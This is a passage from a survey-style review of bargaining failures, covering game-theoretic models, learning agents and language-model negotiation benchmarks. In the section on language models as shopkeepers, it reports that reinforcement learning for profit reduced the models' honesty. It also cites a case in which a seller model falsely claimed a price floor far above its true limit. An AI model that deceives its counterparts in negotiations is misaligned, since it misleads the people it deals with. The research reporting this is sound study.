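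Models in later work still had trouble keeping track of values. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a version in which the program repeats a player's own values before every turn, because untrained models otherwise drift away from them during long conversations. Inferring the partner's values is even harder. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), a model without worked examples identified the partner's ranking of the three item types about 17% of the time, no better than guessing among the six possible rankings. The best version with a few examples did so about 60% of the time, which suggests that conversation can reveal hidden values but that a model needs help to infer them.

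In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance trained small language models with nine billion parameters in two ways. Some learned against a fixed partner, while others learned in pairs, each adjusting to the other and rewarded only for its own points. The researchers then matched the trained models with different partners on 1,000 unseen item pools. These partners included two strong general models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, that had received no training on the game. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement.

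| Agent | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed small model | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| Trained against a fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| Trained jointly, first agent | 97.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 71.9 |
| Trained jointly, second agent | 97.4 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 70.6 |
| GLM-5.2, no training on the game | – | 95.2 | 84.4 | 95.2 |
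| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no training on the game | – | 84.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 |

Joint training worked better with outside partners. Wang and colleagues interpret the low figures in the last column for the agents with fixed partners as a sign that those agents had learned to exploit one opponent, and they report no such collapse under joint training. Yet the jointly trained agents also lose about 26 percentage points when they play copies of themselves. When the two played each other, one received 56% of the points available to it and the other 81%, counting only games with a deal. Each may have learned to play one part in this unequal arrangement.

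By August 2026, a trained or strong model could reach a deal in well over nine games out of ten with some partners, but in only half to three quarters of games with others. The agreement rates don't separate failures caused by clashing demands from those caused by confusion about how to close a deal.

### How much conflict the game contains

Hidden values let players gain by lying in Deal or No Deal, but they rarely give a rational player a reason to let the talks fail, because both players know that no deal means zero. Suppose A knows B's values in the worked split and can make one final offer. A can keep everything except one book, which gives A 9 points and B 2, and B will accept because refusing gives it nothing. A risks a refusal only if it does not know B's values and offers an item that B considers worthless. In the crisis model of the first section, by contrast, A did not know how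 well B would do without a deal, so a hard demand could provoke a fight.

That danger would return if the players kept the same items and values, but a failure to agree gave A 4 points and gave B either 1 or 7, with equal probability and known only to B. A can offer the 6 and 8 split, which B always accepts, or demand 9 and leave B 2. B accepts the harder demand only if its fallback is 1, so A averages half of 9 plus half of 4, or 6.5. That is more than 6, so a self-interested A will take the risk. Half of all games will then end without a deal, leaving the players with 4 and 7 although 6 and 8 was available. The change needs only a new rule for scoring failures, and it would let an experimenter vary how many points the players lose by failing to agree.

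Players in Deal or No Deal also can't commit to a demand in advance or threaten each other with a score below zero. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, class it among the games in which offers bind nobody until someone accepts them. Once both players have entered the same division, the program carries it out, so neither can break the deal. An agent trained to repeat one demand whatever its partner does behaves as though it were committed, and two such agents will fail to agree whenever their demands clash. This would explain why some agents in Wang and colleagues' study agree so rarely with their own copies. But those agents never chose to commit, so the game can't show when an agent would commit if it could.

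Many of the agents had also trained together, or against a partner built from the same human dialogues. Cao and colleagues found that even when one prosocial agent learned to communicate with five others, each pair used the symbols differently. Li and colleagues found that their most cooperative agent did worse with people than with other agents from its own population, and suspected that it relied on conventions only those agents shared. High agreement between such partners shows that they have found a way to divide the items, but a new partner may not know it.

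## Ultimatum and alternating-offer games played by learners

Deal or No Deal combines hidden values, several kinds of item and free conversation, so it is often hard to tell why a pair failed to agree. Economists also study two much simpler games, the ultimatum game and the alternating-offer game, in which the players divide a single sum and nothing is hidden. Each has an exact theoretical prediction, so an experimenter can measure how far a learner departs from it.

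### Two games in which agreement should be immediate

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money gains by accepting any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this will offer the smallest amount possible. These strategies form the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each player's plan is best at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

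The game has many other Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything below 40%. The proposer's best reply is to offer 40%, and the responder loses nothing by her plan because she never has to carry it out. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because the responder would do better to accept 10% if the proposer offered it.

In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offer game, published in 1982, a player who refuses an offer makes the next one, and the two take turns until they agree. Each round of delay reduces the value of a player's share, multiplying it by that player's discount factor, *d*<sub>1</sub> for player 1 and *d*<sub>2</sub> for player 2.

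Let *x* be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and *y* the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Each needs to offer the other only what waiting a round would be worth, so 1 − *x* = *d*<sub>2</sub>*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*<sub>1</sub>*x*. Solving the two equations gives

*x* = (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub>)

If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets about 0.526 and player 2 gets 0.474. If player 2's factor falls to 0.5, player 1 gets 0.909. If it falls to zero, player 1 gets everything, as in the ultimatum game. More patient bargainers seem to do better in real markets too. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million alternating-offer negotiations on eBay, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

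The players should also agree in the first round of the alternating-offer game, as *Information Bargaining* (2025) notes in its account of Rubinstein's result. Player 2 can foresee what would follow a refusal, and player 1's first offer already gives player 2 as much as refusing would. A refusal in either game therefore means that the players are still learning, that they care about something besides their own share, or that the game includes private information.

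### What people refuse

People often refuse offers in ultimatum games. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982 and found that proposers most commonly offered half. In a later experiment in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, each person played ten times in the same role, against a different opponent each time. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) lists the demands and refusals from the first two rounds of that experiment. The table combines the data from all four countries.

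| Share the proposer demanded | Number of demands | Refused | Proposer's average earnings, as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 105 | 15% | 42% |
| About 60% | 57 | 19% | 48% |
| About 70% | 25 | 52% | 34% |
| About 80% | 13 | 62% | 31% |
| About 90% | 13 | 62% | 35% |

Each refusal is a bargaining failure. Because greedy demands risked refusal, a proposer who cared only about money did best by asking for about 60%, although there were few observations of the highest demands.

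Experience did not bring people much closer to the prediction. In the tenth round, the most common demand was still half in the United States and Slovenia, while it was 60% in Israel, and 55% and 60% were the most common in Japan. This may be because people dislike unfair offers enough to give up money to reject them, but learners that care only about their own payoff can also stop far short of the predicted outcome.

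### Why simple learners stop short

Roth and Erev simulated players who tend to repeat strategies that have earned them more. Each player has a number, called a propensity, for every strategy, and chooses a strategy with probability proportional to its propensity. After each round, the player adds its payoff to the propensity of the strategy it used. In their simplified ultimatum game, the players divide 10. The proposer demands a whole number from 1 to 9, and the responder sets the highest demand it will accept.

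Suppose a player's nine propensities start equal and add up to 10, so the player chooses each strategy with probability 11%. A proposer who demands 5 and gets it will demand 5 again with probability 41%. A responder who accepts a demand of 9 earns only 1, which raises the probability of the strategy "accept up to 9" to 19%. If the responder refuses a demand of 9, neither player's propensities change. When the proposer demands 5, a responder willing to accept 9 earns no more than one with a limit of 5, so responders don't learn from moderate demands to accept higher ones.

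Proposers therefore learn to avoid extreme demands before responders learn to accept them. Once those demands are rare, responders get few chances to learn to accept them.

Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations from random starting propensities. In a version that drops any strategy once its probability falls below 1%, only five simulations had 9 as the most common demand after 100,000 rounds. In a version with occasional experimentation and gradual forgetting, eighty had 8 as the most common demand, and five longer runs reached 9 by the millionth round. Learners can thus take longer than any realistic experiment to reach the theoretical prediction of 9.

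Some lopsided outcomes are easier to learn. In a market game where several buyers bid for one object, theory predicts that the seller gets almost the whole gain. Both human and simulated buyers moved quickly towards that outcome, because a buyer who bids too little loses the object to someone else.

When Roth and Erev started the simulations from each country's early behaviour, the differences between countries persisted. The most common demand typically rose from 5 to 6 within about four rounds in the Israeli simulations, but stayed at 5 for 1,000 rounds in most of the Slovenian ones. This supports the learning account, but the model takes people's first choices as given. It doesn't explain why so many began by asking for half, which could still reflect a sense of fairness.

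Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, reached a similar conclusion with large populations of proposers and responders dividing a sum of 40. Strategies that earn more than average spread, while a small fraction of players misread the game and choose at random. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the share of proposers who offer *i*, it changes at the rate

(1 − δ) *x*<sub>i</sub> (π<sub>i</sub> − π̄) + δ (θ<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>)

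where π<sub>i</sub> is the payoff from offering *i*, π̄ is the average payoff among proposers, δ is the fraction who misread the game and θ<sub>i</sub> is the chance that such a player offers *i*. Responders follow the same rule with their own fraction.

The outcome depended on which side made more mistakes. With 1% of proposers misreading the game, offers settled at 9 when 10% of responders misread it, at 7 when 1% did, at 3 when 0.1% did and at 1 when 0.01% did. Responders who misread the game keep reintroducing the habit of refusing low offers. If low offers are rare, refusing them reduces a responder's payoff so little that the habit survives, and proposers then have a reason to avoid low offers.

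Gale and colleagues expected responders to make more mistakes because people pay less attention when little is at stake, and a responder facing tiny offers has almost nothing to lose. When they made error rates depend on the stakes, offers settled at 9 in all sixteen settings they tried. They warned against attaching any importance to that number, which changes with the assumptions about mistakes.

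In these settled populations almost nobody refuses an offer, because proposers no longer make offers that responders would refuse. In the human experiments, though, refusals often continue into the later rounds. Gale and colleagues think those experiments stop while people are still learning, but a lasting dislike of unfairness would produce the same pattern over ten rounds.

Experimenters can separate the two explanations by training an artificial responder against a fixed proposer that makes every offer equally often. A responder rewarded only with money should gradually learn to accept everything, whereas one whose reward includes fairness should keep refusing low offers. Simulations by Gale and colleagues suggest that if the proposer then began to learn too, it would make low offers to the responder that accepts everything. In those simulations, proposers ended up offering one unit when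 all responders started out willing to accept one unit.

### Neural networks that bid and accept

Later work replaced these small tables of propensities with neural networks. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to divide three items over at most 20 rounds. One network decided whether to accept the opponent's latest offer, and another produced a counter-offer. Each learned to estimate its expected reward, and training used that estimate to evaluate the network's choices. The agent valued the items at 1, 2 and 3 points, while its opponent valued them at 3, 2 and 1. The agent lost a point if the two reached no agreement by the deadline.

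Some opponents conceded on a fixed schedule whatever the agent did. The bidding network learned to exploit them by making unacceptable offers until near the deadline, when their terms had become generous. Against an opponent that conceded steadily, the best version averaged 5.05 of the 6 available points. Late deals lost no value in this test because the items kept their full value over time. The accepting network, which decided when to stop waiting, usually settled a little too early.

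Another opponent answered concessions with concessions and estimated which items the agent wanted. Against this opponent, the agent learned to reach a deal in four moves that was close to the Nash bargaining solution, worth about 4 points to each side.

Chang also trained agents in self-play on a simplified game in which they could offer only an even split or a 90–10 split. They learned to finish almost at once when the prize shrank by 10% each round, as theory predicts, and to wait until close to the deadline when it grew by 30%. The number of rounds before agreement would therefore be a poor measure of waste unless waiting reduces the players' payoffs.

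In self-play with three items and a discount factor of 0.95, the accepting side at first took whatever it was offered. After about 1,600 training steps, it began to let negotiations fail, and both sides' rewards fell to −1. The side making the offers then became more generous. Chang interprets this as a non-credible threat, one that a rational player would not carry out because doing so would also hurt them.

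The training curves show failures followed by better offers, but that isn't enough to establish a threat. A network that refused at random while exploring could produce the same sequence, since the proposer would still learn that low offers sometimes fail. A better test would be whether the responder refuses low offers but accepts fair ones at the same point in the game. The test would also have to distinguish a failed negotiation from an ordinary refusal, which can be rational when there is time left for another offer.

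Chang compares the result with an evolutionary study by Nowak, Page and Sigmund, in which fair behaviour spread once players could learn what their partners had refused before. Self-play may have a similar effect because the two sides meet thousands of times, so a refusal that lowers the responder's payoff in one game can improve the offers it receives in later ones.

### Language models and the expectation of fairness

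Language models usually play these games without having learned them through rewards, but their training data includes a great deal of text about fairness. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models tend to refuse low offers unless the experimenter tells them to maximise their own payoff. How closely their play matches that of people varies with the model and the prompt.

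The language of the prompt can matter. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) compared ultimatum games in four languages, averaging results over many pairings of models. The games lasted between two and three conversation rounds on average, so they were not strict one-offer games.

| Language | Average first offer | Acceptance rate | Average payoffs of the two players, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
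| English | 42.8 | 92% | 98.3 |
| Hindi | 46.0 | 84% | 95.5 |
| Gujarati | 44.6 | 75% | 89.7 |
| Punjabi | 41.1 | 69% | 88.9 |

The first offers differ little, so they cannot explain most of the gap in acceptance. Combined payoffs also fall less sharply than acceptance rates, so the acceptance rate alone would overstate the deadweight loss. Because the rules were the same in every language, a refusal by a language model is weak evidence about the game's incentives.

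Instructions don't fully control the models either. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports 2,700 simulated ultimatum games between players with different attitudes, such as greedy, fair or selfless, and different ways of reasoning about each other. A smaller test used four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. A selfless proposer should have kept at most 30% of the money, but the models did not do this consistently. The test had only ten games per condition, which is enough to detect large failures but not to rank the models reliably.

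Alternating offers are a harder test of reasoning, especially with a deadline. *STRIDE* (2024) tested whether language-model agents reach the subgame-perfect equilibrium in games of three, six and nine rounds, with ten randomly drawn pairs of discount factors for each length. To find the right offer, a player has to reason backwards from the last round, in which the proposer can take everything. If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer should get 91% in the three-round game, 25% in the six-round game and 73% in the nine-round game. A model that favours a roughly even split would be wrong in all three. It would be close to right in Rubinstein's game without a deadline, where the first proposer gets 53%, so a near-even split in that game could come from good reasoning or just from the model's preference for even splits.

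*GLEE* (2024), a collection of economic games for language models, includes Rubinstein's game with free-text messages. The experimenter can choose whether the players know each other's discount factors and whether they know when the game will end. People have played the collection's games against language models. In the bargaining game, they saw the discount factor as inflation, which gives people a concrete reason to settle early. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses these people's choices, along with data from other games, to test how well models predict human decisions.

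### When patience is hidden

Rubinstein's prediction of immediate agreement depends on each player knowing how patient the other is. Suppose A and B divide 100, A's discount factor is 0.9, and B's is either 0.9 (patient) or 0.5 (impatient). Only B knows which, and A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B is patient. With full information, A would offer a patient B 47.4 and an impatient B 9.1. An impatient B therefore has a reason to claim to be patient, so A cannot rely on that claim.

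B can prove that it is patient by waiting. Suppose that B can leave the table for as many rounds as it likes, and that A cannot make another offer until B returns. A opens with 9.1 and raises its offer to 47.4 only if B stays away for three rounds. An impatient B takes the 9.1, because 47.4 after three rounds is worth only 5.9 to it now, while a patient B values the later offer at 34.5 and waits. Two rounds would be too few, because an impatient B would value the later offer at 11.8 and wait as well.

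A patient B thus gets its deal late. In present value, A receives 38.4 and B receives 34.5, whereas immediate agreement would have given them 52.6 and 47.4. The delay is a bargaining failure even though the players eventually agree, because more than a quarter of the value is lost by then. A still does better by opening with the low offer, which earns it 77.8 on average, compared with 65.5 if it offers every B the 34.5 that a patient B would accept at once.

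The example depends on B being able to stay away. If A could improve its offer immediately after a refusal, it would have reason to do so as soon as it suspected B was patient. An impatient B would then refuse too, and a single refusal would no longer prove that B was patient. A testbed for this kind of signalling should therefore let agents choose how long to wait, or let the experimenter vary the time between offers.

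The effect of a hidden outside option, meaning what a party can get elsewhere, can depend on whether the party can collect it while still bargaining. A worker with savings or other income can hold out longer in a strike than one without, so a long strike can reveal strength. But if a party can collect its outside option only by leaving for good, it may have no reason to wait. Any delay long enough to deter a weak party from copying it could make the later deal worth less to a strong party than leaving at once, in which case the strong party would reveal its strength by leaving rather than by agreeing late.

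*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) and *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) both test methods for finding equilibria from simulated play. They use a version of the item-splitting game that comes close to the hidden-option problem. Each player has a private outside offer, which it receives if the talks fail, and the game includes a discount factor. During the talks, a player may also reveal whether its outside offer is low or high. If this signal is always accurate, a player with a strong outside offer can prove it without waiting, so an experimenter interested in delay would need to remove the option to reveal it.

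*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) studies bargaining in which a player may be unable to tell whether it has faced the same decision before, and finds equilibria in which agreement comes late. A network that receives the current offer but neither the round number nor the earlier offers is in much the same position, so its delays might come from this missing information even if no player is trying to signal anything.

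No study yet seems to show convincingly that learners discover how to use delay as a signal. Roth and Erev's players had no later round to wait for, and Chang's agents learned to wait for opponents who conceded on a schedule. A convincing study would have to show that patient agents settle later than impatient ones when their patience is hidden, and that their partners make better offers after a long wait. The delay should then disappear when the experimenter makes the discount factors public and retrains the agents.

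## Buyers and sellers who hide their prices

Bargainers can hide their price limits as well as their patience. In an ordinary sale, the seller has a lowest price she would accept, the buyer has a highest price he would pay, and each does better if the other guesses that limit wrong. If the buyer's limit is above the seller's, any price in between leaves both better off, so ending without a sale is a bargaining failure. A theorem from 1983 shows that in many cases where these limits are hidden, no bargaining rules can prevent every failure.

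### Why some worthwhile sales must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller with a single object and one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can make every worthwhile sale happen in equilibrium if four conditions hold:

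- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The two ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Either side can refuse to take part after learning their own value.
- Nobody outside the bargain adds money.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids, arbitration and every other procedure. Under any set of rules, a broker could ask each side in confidence for their value, then carry out the strategy that side would have used. Neither side would gain by lying, because the broker would do what they would have done themselves. It is therefore enough to show that no broker can get honest answers and also complete every worthwhile sale.

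Suppose each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the broker completes every worthwhile sale, a buyer with value *v* buys with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. The buyer might report a slightly lower value in the hope of paying less. To prevent this, the broker must let a buyer's average gain rise with his value at a rate equal to his probability of buying. A buyer with value *v* must therefore gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Sellers must also gain at least 1/6 on average, by the same reasoning. But worthwhile sales create an average gain of only 1/6 per pair, to be shared by both sides, so the broker would need a subsidy of another 1/6.

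A testbed designer can remove this problem by accident. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all with equal probability. Every worthwhile sale then goes through at a fixed price of 2. A fixed price also works if the seller's range ends where the buyer's begins.

### What the double auction loses

In a double auction, the buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, the object sells at the average of the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *c* asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

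The seller's ask is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises his bid *b* slightly, he gains *v* − *b* on each additional sale but pays half of the increase on every sale he would have made anyway. These effects balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives his bidding rule.

If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks 0.52 and the buyer bids 0.48, so they don't trade even though both could gain. If it is worth 0.7 to the buyer instead, he bids 0.55 and they trade at 0.53. In general, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

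A sale is worthwhile for half of all buyer-seller pairs, but only 9/32 of pairs trade, so 44% of worthwhile sales fail. These are the sales with the least to gain, so the average gain per pair is still 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6.

Traders who are not in equilibrium can do better or worse than this. Crawford (2016), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, examined naive traders who assume that the other side names a price at random between 0 and 1. These traders expect better prices than they will get, so they demand too much. He also examined traders who expect to meet naive ones and therefore make less aggressive offers. The table adds honest bidding and a fixed price for comparison.

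| Behaviour | When the object sells | Worthwhile sales completed | Possible value captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides name their true values | Buyer's value is higher | 100% | 100% |
| Both expect a naive partner | Buyer's value is higher by about 1/6 | About two thirds | 92% |
| Linear equilibrium | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 50% | 75% |
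| Both are naive | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

(Crawford gives the naive traders' average gain as 1/24, but his trading rule implies 1/12, which is half of 1/6.)

When both sides bid honestly, they capture all the possible gains from trade, but honest bidding is easy to exploit. A buyer who bids two thirds of his value against an honest seller raises his average gain from 1/12 to 1/9 and lowers hers from 1/12 to 1/27.

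A selfish trader playing as well as possible may still miss 44% of worthwhile sales, and an agent that misses none may be easy to exploit. Before blaming agents for lost value, an experimenter needs to know how much of the loss was unavoidable. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unavoidable loss is about 16% of the possible value, because Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no trading rules have a better equilibrium than the double auction's. Other distributions need their own calculation, and Crawford notes that the double auction is usually not the best procedure for them.

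An experimenter can find avoidable failures by making the values public, or by keeping them secret and changing only how the agents reason. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, a 2024 benchmark by Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, had six copies of a language model negotiate over a project such as an airport, each with secret scores for the options. About 7% of the possible deals could win enough support to pass. GPT-4's final proposal succeeded in 15% of games when the prompt made it go through every reasoning step the researchers had devised, and in 81% when they removed two of those steps, scoring earlier proposals and listing candidate deals. The secret scores were the same under both prompts, so most of the failures under the first were avoidable.

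### Language models as shopkeepers and customers

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice, soap and canned tuna. They used another model to write 4,561 scenarios and ran their main experiment on ten of them. Each agent had a price limit beyond which it would do better to trade on the open market. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. Once the bid reached the ask, they traded at the midpoint, as in the double auction.

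The experiment had four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. Each of five models played 80 games per condition against a copy of itself.

The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of games in every condition. But the theorem does not apply, because the sellers' and buyers' ranges did not overlap. The rice sellers' limits lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyers' between $2.10 and $3.00, so $2.10 was always acceptable to both. The high deal rate is therefore weak evidence about how the models would cope when a sale might not be worthwhile.

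How the buyer and seller split the gains was more surprising. The table shows each side's average share of the gap between their price limits, counting games without a deal as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller does | Seller's share when only the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
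| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

In every case the less informed side got more than half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues call this the opposite of what game theory predicts, but the contrast is weaker than that because the prediction depends on who makes the offers. If both sides name prices at the same time in a single round and know both limits, any price between the limits can be an equilibrium.

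They suggest that the uninformed agent opens with an extreme price and the informed one moves towards it. Evidence from *GLEE*, the collection of economic games described earlier, fits this poorly. When a person and a language model divided a sum, the correlation between the opening offer and the opener's final payoff was 0.63 if the model opened, but only 0.18 if the person did. Those results come from older models playing a different game, so they do not settle the question. Another possibility is that an informed model can see the exact midpoint and treats it as fair, while an uninformed model starts from the edge of the range it was given. An experimenter could test this by changing that range without changing the actual limits.

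GPT-5.2 also rated the transcripts for honesty and credulity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means lying outright, 1 means making misleading claims, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. When only one agent knew both limits, that agent's honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed agents' credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. In one game in which each agent knew only its own limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have sold a loaf of bread for $1.32 but claimed it could not go below $2.30, and the loaf sold at that price.

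Believing the other side's claims should have cost the uninformed side money, so it cannot explain why that side did better. Average earnings also do not show whether dishonesty was profitable, because each model played against itself and nearly every game ended in a deal. The buyer's and seller's shares therefore had to average about half, whatever the agents said.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. The model's reward was its share of the gap between the limits, or zero if there was no deal. They used two methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update to the model.

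Buyers trained against a fixed seller lowered the price by about 45% of the gap when the seller did not know their limit. Sellers trained against a fixed buyer raised the price but lost deals. In the condition they had trained on, sellers trained with GRPO raised the price by 35% of the gap and increased their average share by 31 points, although the deal rate fell by 13 percentage points. Sellers trained with CISPO raised the price by 47% of the gap, but their share rose by only 18 points because the deal rate fell by 28 points.

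Its buyers did even worse. Their average share of the gap fell from 63% to −3% because they often paid more than their own limit. Those purchases would count as successes in a deal rate, although the buyers would have been better off walking away.

When one model learned to play both roles against itself, the price shifted in the seller's favour and fewer games ended in a deal. After training with CISPO, the two sides together captured 83% of the available gain in games where only the buyer knew both limits, down from 90% before training. The ranges still did not overlap, so all of the extra loss was avoidable.

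Training also lowered the trained side's honesty score, by about 0.35 for buyers and by 0.44 or 0.72 for sellers in the conditions they had trained on. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that rewarding profit produced deception without any special incentive to deceive. But their own example suggests that part of the fall in honesty scores may reflect tougher prices accompanied by the same polite language. A salt seller opened with almost the same bland message about a fair price before and after joint training, while its first ask rose from $5.50 to $7.00, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge scored the seller's honesty at 2 before training and 0 after.

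### Counting failed deals elsewhere

GLEE's price-negotiation game is harder in one respect, because buyers and sellers draw their values from the same four levels, so some sales are not worthwhile. GLEE counts a game as efficient if a worthwhile sale happens at a price that suits both sides, or if the seller keeps an object that is worth at least as much to her as to the buyer. The table shows the difference in percentage points from games with one round, hidden values and no messages.

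| Number of rounds | Values hidden | Values known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +6.8 |
| 10 | +9.2 | +16.7 |
| Many, with no known end | +5.5 | +17.4 |

Knowing the values helped in games of every length, most of all in open-ended ones. When values were hidden, the thirteen models, all from 2024 or early 2025, did worse in open-ended games than in ten-round games. This may be because hiding the values leads models to hold out for a better price, and without a known deadline they have little reason to stop. Allowing free-text messages made little difference. The theorem assumes a continuous range of values, so it cannot show how much of the gap between the two columns was unavoidable.

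An agent's instructions can also change how often it reaches a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations, including the sale of a chair, and could walk away from any of them. Agents with warmer instructions reached significantly more deals but claimed less in each one, so comparing only completed deals would have favoured the colder agents. In negotiations over several issues, the warmer agents' extra deals more than made up for claiming less in each. People chose their own instructions, however, so the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways.

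Some apparent bargaining failures have other causes. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiated prices and a matching system then paired them. The shippers had only a noisy estimate of the usual price. One language model with 70 billion parameters secured a match in 2.5% of negotiations because its replies exceeded a 90-second time limit. The match rate of a carrier agent trained in isolated negotiations fell from 62% in a balanced market to 16% when it had to compete for scarce shippers. A match rate also differs from a deal rate, because an agent can agree on a price and then lose the customer to a cheaper rival.

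### Why war is not a sale

A buyer who refuses a price goes home without the object, but a state that refuses an offer may lose the whole prize in a war. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) worked out how much this difference changes bargaining theory. In their model, a government makes an offer to a rebel group. If the group refuses, the two sides fight for a period, and either may win outright. If neither does, the government can make another offer.

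When the rebels hide only their cost of fighting, the model behaves like a sale. The government would raise its offer soon after a refusal, so even rebels with high costs have reason to wait for the better one. As the time between offers shrinks, the expected length of the war approaches zero. In the earlier example, a hidden cost caused fights because A could make only one offer.

Hidden strength, unlike a hidden cost, affects what fighting is worth to both sides. Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100 and a fight costs each of them 10. A wins with probability 0.7 if B is weak and 0.3 if B is strong, and A thinks B is twice as likely to be weak. A strong B will not accept less than 60, which would leave A with 40. But fighting is worth 60 to A against a weak B and 20 against a strong one, or 46.7 on average, so A would rather fight than make an offer that every B would accept. With the hidden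 cost, A was better off making such an offer. Fearon and Jin found that hidden strength can sustain wars lasting years even when the government can make offers in quick succession.

Fighting can also reveal whether a rebel group is strong. Suppose a weak group has a 50% chance of surviving a year of war and a strong one has a 90% chance. A government that initially puts the chance that the rebels are strong at one in three should raise it to 47% if they survive one year and 62% if they survive two. A used-car buyer, by contrast, learns about the car only from how the seller behaves, unless, in Fearon and Jin's example, they bargain while driving it across the country and the buyer can see how it runs.

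The other difference is that a combatant can reopen a settlement. Someone who overpays for a used car usually cannot undo the purchase. If A gives B 60 and then learns that B is weak, A can return to war and expect 60 for itself instead of 40. When Fearon and Jin allow this in their model, the government may make no serious offer for a long time, because rebels who accepted one could reveal that they are weak and prompt the government to change its terms. Once the fighting has revealed enough about the rebels' strength, the government suddenly makes an offer that they are certain to accept. Fearon and Jin argue that many real wars follow this pattern, though their draft model has only two types of rebel group and lets only the government make offers.

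A designer could adapt a price-haggling testbed to study armed conflict by making each refusal start a costly contest whose result depends on hidden strength, and by letting either side return to fighting after a deal. The testbed could then be used to test the model's prediction that faster offers should nearly eliminate fighting when only costs are hidden, but that long fights should remain possible when strength is hidden.

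## Bargaining between independently trained agents

Two agents can know each other's payoffs exactly and still fail to reach a deal that would benefit both if their developers trained them on different ideas of fairness. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and in 2021 they built two learning environments to produce it. The environments test whether two cooperative agents can settle on the same way to cooperate.

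### One game, several fair answers

The simpler environment repeats the lopsided concert game from the first section. A gets 4 and B gets 1 if both choose Bach, each gets 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Neither agent can gain from a mismatch, so neither has an incentive to defect.

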